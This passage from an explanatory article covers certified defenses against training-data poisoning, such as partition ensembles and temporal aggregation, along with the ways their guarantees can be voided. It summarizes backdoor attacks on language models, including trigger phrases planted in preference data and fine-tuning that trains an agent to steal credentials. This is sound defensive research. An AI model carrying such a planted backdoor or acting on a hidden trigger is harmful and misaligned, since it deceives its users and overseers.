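The second set of experiments covers training that teaches a model to prefer helpful and harmless replies. Ghitu and Wicker used human judgments about pairs of replies, collected by the AI company Anthropic, and trained ensembles of 20 base models from three language models. No budget can exceed 10 changes with ensembles of this size. The table shows the share of prompts for which the first token is certified, with stability from plain DPA voting.

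| Model | Stability, 5 changes | Validity, 5 changes | Stability, 9 changes | Validity, 9 changes | Validity, 9 changes, collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 70.2% | 99.1% | 45.5% | 54.8% | 99.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 45.2% | 98.5% | 9.6% | 26.2% | 95.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 67.4% | 95.6% | 22.5% | 38.6% | 92.6% |

At five changes, the harmful first token is ruled out for nearly every prompt, although many replies could still begin with a different token than before. At nine changes, close to the maximum, both guarantees require a nearly unanimous vote, and validity has less of an advantage.

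The headline result of over 90% validity at a budget of nine comes from the last column, which reports a collective certificate for batches of 100 prompts. For individual prompts, the share is between 26% and 55%.

The collective figures also look too high. For Gemma2-2B, the certificates for individual prompts fail on 34% of prompts at seven changes. An attacker who controls nine base models has at least nine votes for the harmful token on every prompt and loses only if another token gets at least nine of the other eleven. By a simple count of the possible votes, even an attacker who chose the nine models at random would succeed on more than half of these prompts at once, or about a fifth of all prompts. A valid collective certificate could then protect at most about 80% of prompts, well below the reported 95.5%.

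Ghitu and Wicker's published optimization problem allows the attacker to use only base models that already vote for the harmful token, but their proof excludes exactly those models. This may be a misprint in the formula, but the mismatch makes the collective results hard to rely on without an independent check. The figures for individual prompts don't depend on that formula.

Stability over several tokens is much harder to certify. With Run-Off Election, the average certified passage for all three models was about eight tokens long against one change and about one token long against nine. TPA certified validity for longer. For individual prompts, it ruled out the harmful reply for an average of 20 to 25 tokens against one change and 8 to 9 tokens against nine.

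### Attacks on the preference-trained ensembles

Ghitu and Wicker also attacked the ensembles with far more poison than the certificates cover. They altered about 10% of the preference data so that a trigger phrase would make the model mention a chosen company, person or topic. Their attack success rate is the increase in such mentions compared with a model trained on clean data.

In three of the strongest cases, the ensemble cut this rate from 48.9% to 5.7%, from 47.0% to 1.9% and from 40.5% to 2.9%. The 40–48% figure quoted earlier comes from these cases, which are not typical. The single model's rate was below 16% in half of the 24 combinations of model, target and randomness setting. The ensemble's rate was lower than the single model's in all 24.

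Some of the reduction may come from shorter training rather than from voting. To keep the total amount of training equal, Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each base model for 250. With the batches of 80 examples used for OLMo-1B, the single model processed about 40,000 poisoned examples, counting repeats, and each base model about 2,000. Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor needs a certain number of training steps that include poison. If so, a single model trained for 250 steps might also have resisted the backdoor. Testing such a model would separate the two effects.

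### How these budgets compare with fine-tuning attacks

For tool calls, the certified budget is larger than the budgets of some working attacks. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 poisoned samples to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch languages, and the median tool-call certificate covers up to 248 insertions. That is still too few to cover the roughly 1,000 examples used to train an agent to steal credentials. The preference-training certificates cover at most nine or ten changes, fewer than any of these attacks used.

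Fine-tuning needs so little data per base model that a moderately large training set can close the gap for simple backdoors. The next table shows how many examples each base model would get if the defender covered 90 or 1,000 insertions with unanimous votes.

| Fine-tuning examples | Examples per base model, covering 90 insertions | Examples per base model, covering 1,000 insertions |
|---|---|---|
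| 1,000 | 6 | less than 1 |
| 10,000 | 56 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 556 | 50 |

If 100 examples per base model are enough, as they were for tool calls, a certificate covering 90 insertions requires 18,000 training examples, and one covering 1,000 requires 200,000. A harder task might need more examples per base model, and more disagreement among the base models' votes would also raise both totals.

The certified tool-call budgets come from ordinary test prompts and don't carry over to prompts that contain a trigger, even when they are larger than the attack budgets. Ghitu and Wicker leave triggered backdoors as an open problem.

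The certificates also assume that the starting model is clean. For tool calls, the assumption covers all of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct's pretraining and instruction training. For preference training, it covers everything before the preference data. Every base model starts as a copy of the same network, so a backdoor planted during pretraining would be in all 500 copies before fine-tuning began. All 500 could then vote for the attacker's output, and the ensemble would certify that output with the largest possible budget.

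## What can a deployer conclude from a certified result?

If a prediction has a certified budget of *r*, a deployer can conclude that no *r* or fewer changes to the training data would have altered it. Levine and Feizi prove this for a single input when the deterministic training procedure, the hash function and the number of partitions are fixed. Under those conditions, the certificate holds against any attacker who makes at most *r* changes, even one who knows the code, hash function and random seeds and uses an unpublished method. It also covers changes unrelated to an attack, such as careless labels or photographs that their owners withdraw.

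### What the certificate leaves open

| Event | Covered by a certificate for *r* changes? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown attack with at most *r* changes | Yes | The proof allows any inserted, altered or removed samples |
| An attack with more than *r* changes | No | The proof gives no information about larger attacks |
| A different input, such as a cropped copy of the same photograph | No | The base models vote again, so the copy has its own budget |
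| A mistake that the model would make without poison | No | The certificate keeps the prediction the same, whether right or wrong |
| Tampering with the finished parameters or the code that counts votes | No | The proof assumes that the deployer runs the stated procedure |
| Poison in a pretrained component that the deployer trusts | No | The proof treats the component as fixed |

A triggered image is also a different input, and a certificate for it has the limits described earlier.

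An attack with ten poisoned images may still fail against a model with a certified budget of 9. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) explains why for attacks that slightly alter a test input. It calls a certifier, the program that issues certificates, sound if it never issues a false one and complete if it withholds one only when an attack exists. An incomplete certifier may also withhold a certificate because its proof is too weak. For ordinary neural networks, DPA is sound but incomplete, so an ensemble can withstand far more poison than its budget, as the ImageNet ensemble did with the one-pixel trigger.

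More information about the base models can reduce this uncertainty. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) introduces two methods, EnsembleCert and ScaLabelCert, that use details of the networks themselves (white-box information) to calculate the worst case for a partition ensemble under label poisoning. The paper acknowledges that attackers could in principle misuse such knowledge. Ordinary certified budgets carry the same risk, since a published list of them shows which predictions might be easiest to attack.

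### Conditions that void a certificate

DPA's proof depends on each sample affecting only the base model of its own partition. Any step that lets a sample influence other partitions voids the certificate, even if accuracy stays the same.

Nondeterministic training is one way this happens. Suppose a program trains 50 base models one after another and draws all its random numbers from a single stream. An extra image in the first partition can make the program draw more numbers there, so every later base model starts from different parameters. One poisoned image could then change all 50 models. A deployer can prevent this by giving each partition its own fixed seed and turning off operations whose results vary from run to run.

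The order of the samples has to be reproducible as well. Levine and Feizi sort images by comparing their pixel values. In their ImageNet experiments, Wang and Feizi sort by a hash, which is faster. The hash consists of two randomly weighted sums of the pixels. Two images with the same hash would have no defined order, but the chance that any two of the 1.28 million images share both sums is about 10<sup>−17</sup>.

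The certificate is also void if a sample's partition depends on other samples. Levine and Feizi's label-flip variant sorts all the images and assigns them to the partitions in turn, which makes the partitions equal in size. This is safe only because the attacker in that setting can't add or alter images. With images from the web, a deployer has to use a hash instead, but loses little. In the label-flip variant, sorting instead of hashing raised the best median budget from 606 to 645 flips on MNIST and from 387 to 392 on CIFAR-10.

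Calculations on the whole dataset are harder to spot. Image classifiers usually normalize their inputs, for example by subtracting the average pixel value of the training set. Adding one image to 50,000 shifts that average by at most 1/50,000 of the pixel range, but the shift affects every base model, and the proof has no exception for small influences. Levine and Feizi found this problem in a training recipe they had borrowed, which calculated its normalization constants from the entire training set even when it trained on a small part of it. They calculated the constants separately for each partition instead.

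The same reasoning applies to data cleaning. Filtering each image on its own, for instance by file size, is safe, and so is removing exact duplicates, because identical samples have the same hash and land in the same partition. A search for near-duplicates compares images across partitions, so one poisoned image could cause the removal of a clean one in another partition. An outlier detector trained on all the data is worse, since a poisoned image could change its output on any number of others. Even choosing the learning rate that maximizes the ensemble's accuracy makes every base model depend on every sample.

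Pretrained features shared by the base models void the certificate if the attacker could have poisoned the data they were learned from, because that poisoning could affect every base model. A company can avoid learning features from its contributed images by using a model pretrained elsewhere, but it then has to trust whoever made that model.

A deployer may want to replace a slow ensemble with one model trained to imitate it, a technique called distillation. The certificate doesn't carry over to the new model, because poison within the budget for one image can still change the ensemble's answers on other images, and the new model learns from all those answers. Merging the base models' parameters causes a similar problem. Levine and Feizi discuss Federated Averaging, which trains models on separate parts of the data and periodically averages their parameters, and they think a guarantee for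 it would be difficult to derive.

Bagging certificates still hold when training is random, because they concern the probability of each vote. But they do not hold if the deployer normalizes across the whole dataset, learns features from the contributed data or uses distillation.

### A worked case: 50,000 contributed images

Suppose a company trains a ten-class image classifier on 50,000 photographs that users contributed. It wants to know what a malicious contributor could do if each user can upload 20 images. It trains a DPA ensemble of 50 base models and measures a certified accuracy curve on test images it collected itself. The curve is the one Wang and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, with a median of 9.

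The company first has to count the contributor's images in the unit the certificate uses. Adding 20 images counts as 20 changes, so a certificate for 20 changes shows that the prediction is the same as it would have been without this contributor. The company may instead want to know whether the prediction would be the same if the contributor had uploaded 20 honest images. Each poisoned image then replaces an honest one, which counts as two changes, for a total of 40. With 50 base models, the most that can be certified is 25 changes, so no prediction could have a certificate for 40.

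The estimate of the attacker's reach should include everything the contributor can do to the training set. If users can get other people's photographs removed by reporting them as offensive, each removal counts as another change. The estimate should not be based on the number of images that published attacks needed, because a better attack may need fewer and a determined attacker may use more. For this example, we assume that the company checks reports by hand and that 20 is correct.

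Against a contributor who can make 20 changes to the training set, the certified accuracy is 19.4%. The median certified budget of 9 is irrelevant to this case. Of 10,000 test images, the ensemble classifies about 1,940 correctly with a certified budget of at least 20 and another 5,080 correctly with a smaller budget. It misclassifies the remaining 2,980 even without poisoning. The company can promise an accuracy of at least 19.4% after the worst attack by one contributor. Actual accuracy would probably be much higher, but the certificate can't show that.

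The budgets of individual predictions are more useful to the company. For each new photograph, it can count the votes, compute the budget and flag the prediction if the budget is below 20. A prediction goes unflagged only if the winning class leads the runner-up by at least 40 of the 50 votes, or 41 if the runner-up wins ties. This check works even if the contributor's images are already in the training set, as explained earlier.

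If new photographs resemble the test images, the company will flag between 51% and 81% of them. The lower figure includes only correct predictions whose certified budget is too small, and the upper figure adds all the wrong predictions. The true share is probably near 81%, because the votes for a wrong prediction are rarely almost unanimous. Few companies could afford to have a person check that many photographs.

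Training 250 base models instead of 50 would raise the guarantee to 34.0%, but it would also reduce clean accuracy, as described earlier. Lowering the upload limit is more effective. With the same 50 base models, a limit of ten images would raise the guarantee against one contributor to 46.4%, and a limit of three would raise it to 63.2%. However, the company may then need more contributors to collect the same amount of data.

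### Many accounts, and poison counted by source

An upload limit applies to each account, and one person may hold several accounts. The table uses the points that Wang and colleagues report to show how quickly the guarantee disappears for the ensemble of 50. The last row follows from the ceiling.

| Images the attacker can add | Certified accuracy | Accounts needed at 20 images each | Accounts needed at 5 images each |
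|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 46.4% | 1 | 2 |
| 15 | 33.5% | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 19.4% | 1 | 4 |
| 40 | 0% | 2 | 8 |

With the original limit of 20, a second account is enough to remove every certificate. Two malicious contributors acting independently have the same effect, because the budget applies to the total poison in the training set.

The company could also count poison by source. If it hashes the account name instead of the image, the certified budget becomes a number of accounts. All of a user's photographs then go into the same partition, so one account can affect only one base model no matter how many images it uploads. Replacing an image also no longer counts as two changes, because the new version stays in the same partition.

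If the certified accuracy curve stayed the same, the guarantee against one account would rise from 19.4% to 67.9%, the value at a budget of one. The company would have to measure the curve again, though, because photographs by one person often show similar subjects, so the base models might learn from less varied data and disagree more. This effect should be modest with 20 images per user, since there would be about 2,500 users, or 50 per partition. A few users with thousands of photographs each would be a bigger problem.

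Counting by source makes the certificate depend on how well the company checks that different accounts belong to different people. A single attacker with 30 accounts exceeds the ceiling of 25.

### Limiting when an attack happens

Deployers often have no credible limit on the number of poisoned samples. An attacker can keep posting material online or pose as many users, as Wang and Feizi, in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), point out. They propose certificates that limit an attack in time and allow any number of samples. They measure time in two ways:

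- Earliness is the time from the first poisoned sample to the end of data collection.
- Duration is the time from the first poisoned sample to the last.

Earliness and duration both count the first and last periods in full. If an attacker poisons data in March and April and collection ends in December, the attack has an earliness of ten months and a duration of two.

Their defense, temporal aggregation, trains a new base model each period on the data from the latest *n* periods, and the *k* most recent base models vote. An attack that began *τ* periods ago can't have affected any base model older than that. To certify a prediction against it, the deployer assumes that all *τ* newer models vote for the rival class. Let *a* be the number of older models that vote for the winner and *b* the number that vote for the rival. The prediction is safe if, for every rival,

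*a* ≥ *b* + *τ*

with one more vote needed if the rival wins ties.

Suppose that 24 monthly models classify a news headline. Eighteen vote "politics", four vote "world news" and two vote for other categories. Among the 16 oldest, 12 vote "politics" and three vote "world news". If an attacker who started eight months ago makes the eight newest models all vote "world news", "politics" still wins by 12 votes to 11. If the ninth-newest model also votes "politics", an attacker who started nine months ago could reverse that result. The certified earliness is therefore eight months, regardless of how many headlines the attacker posted in that time.

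A certificate for duration must also cover past attacks, so the deployer checks every group of consecutive base models that an attack of the given length could have affected. If each base model is trained on three months of data, a one-month attack can affect three models. The certified duration is never longer than the certified earliness, because these groups include the most recent one.

Wang and Feizi tested the defense on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published between 2012 and 2017 in 41 categories. They simulated a service that updates its model every month and classifies the following month's headlines. A single model trained on the latest month classified 54.1% of headlines correctly, and an ensemble of 24 monthly models was only slightly less accurate. For a sizable share of the headlines, the ensemble was certifiably safe against attacks that started up to 8 to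 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The ensemble needed little extra training because the service would have trained a new model each month anyway.

The guarantee assumes that attackers can't set the timestamps directly. They can delay an upload or withdraw an old sample and submit it again, but they can't give a poisoned sample a date from before the attack began. A web page that keeps its original publication date after someone edits it would break this assumption. A deployer who collects data continuously can avoid the problem by recording when each version first appeared.

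The experiment also relied on the language model RoBERTa as a trusted component. RoBERTa was released in 2019, after the last headline in the data, and all the base models used its features. Poison in its training text would therefore have reached every base model, regardless of the dates on the headlines.

For the image company, the two kinds of certificate cover different attackers. If its photographs arrived evenly over 24 months, each monthly model would learn from about 2,080 of them. Someone who opened a hundred accounts three months ago could control only three of the 24 votes, but if they uploaded 2,000 poisoned images, no certificate based on the number of samples would hold. A contributor who uploaded one poisoned image a month for 20 months could affect 20 of the 24 monthly models. Under a certificate based on the number of samples, those 20 images count the same as 20 uploaded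 in one afternoon. Wang and Feizi note that a deployer can limit both the time and the number of samples.

### Do certificates mislead the people who rely on them?

*Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure and isn't ready for wide use in real systems. The paper deals mainly with attacks on test inputs, but most of its argument applies to poisoning too. A certificate shows neither whether someone has attacked the model nor whether the prediction is correct. According to the paper, a deployer can act only on a missing certificate, for example by rejecting the input. It warns that certificates can become security theater, reassuring users without protecting them from the attacks they face.

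The image company could easily make this mistake. It could truthfully describe its classifier as "certified against data poisoning" or as having a "median certified budget of 9". A customer would not learn from either description that a single contributor might be able to change most of the predictions, or that the classifier is wrong about three photographs in ten even without poisoning.

Mangal and colleagues had defended certification two years earlier, also for attacks on test inputs. They argue, as Jia and colleagues do for poisoning, that a certificate ends the cycle of new attacks and broken defenses within its threat model, which tests against known attacks can't do. But they acknowledge that few practitioners have adopted certified defenses, and that the link between a robust model and a safe system is relatively unexplored.

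People use "certified defense" to mean a training method, a score on a test set, or a check on each prediction that makes the model abstain when the check fails. The charge that certified defenses mislead users is strongest against the test-set score, which users can easily mistake for a promise about their own input. It is weaker against the check on each prediction, because the deployer can see which photographs lack protection and send those to a person.

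Poisoning certificates of the DPA type allow the attacker to add samples of any content. They therefore avoid a common objection to certificates for test inputs, which is that a real attacker has no reason to keep alterations small. Their weak point is the budget. The certificate has little value if the company can't defend its claim that an attacker can add at most 20 images.

Having a certificate can also be useful. Suppose the company learns that one of its contributors was malicious but doesn't know which one. Every past prediction with a budget of at least 20 is the same as it would have been without that person's images, so the company only has to review the other predictions. If it does identify the contributor, it can delete the images, retrain at most 20 of the 50 base models and compare the old and new predictions directly.

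### Provenance checks and attack tests

A certificate needs a limit on the attacker, which can come from provenance checks that establish where data came from and when. For the image company, these include upload limits, identity checks and a record of when each image arrived. No certificate against poisoning covers changes made to the parameters or code after training, but digital signatures can reveal them. A pretrained component needs a similar record of its origin. However, a signature shows only that a file is unchanged since its maker signed it, and the maker's training data may have been poisoned.

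Attack tests are useful for poisoning budgets larger than the certified one. The company could train copies of its ensemble with 20, 100 and 500 poisoned images and measure the attack success rate for several triggers. Ghitu and Wicker combined certificates and attacks in this way for their preference-trained ensembles.

Tests can also reveal mistakes in the implementation. The company could add one image to the training set, run the entire training process again and compare all 50 base models with the originals. If more than one has changed, some step is passing information between partitions and the certificates are void. If only one has changed, the process may still contain such a step, because a filter or a choice of learning rate might react only to some images. The company therefore has to inspect the code for every calculation that uses more than one partition.
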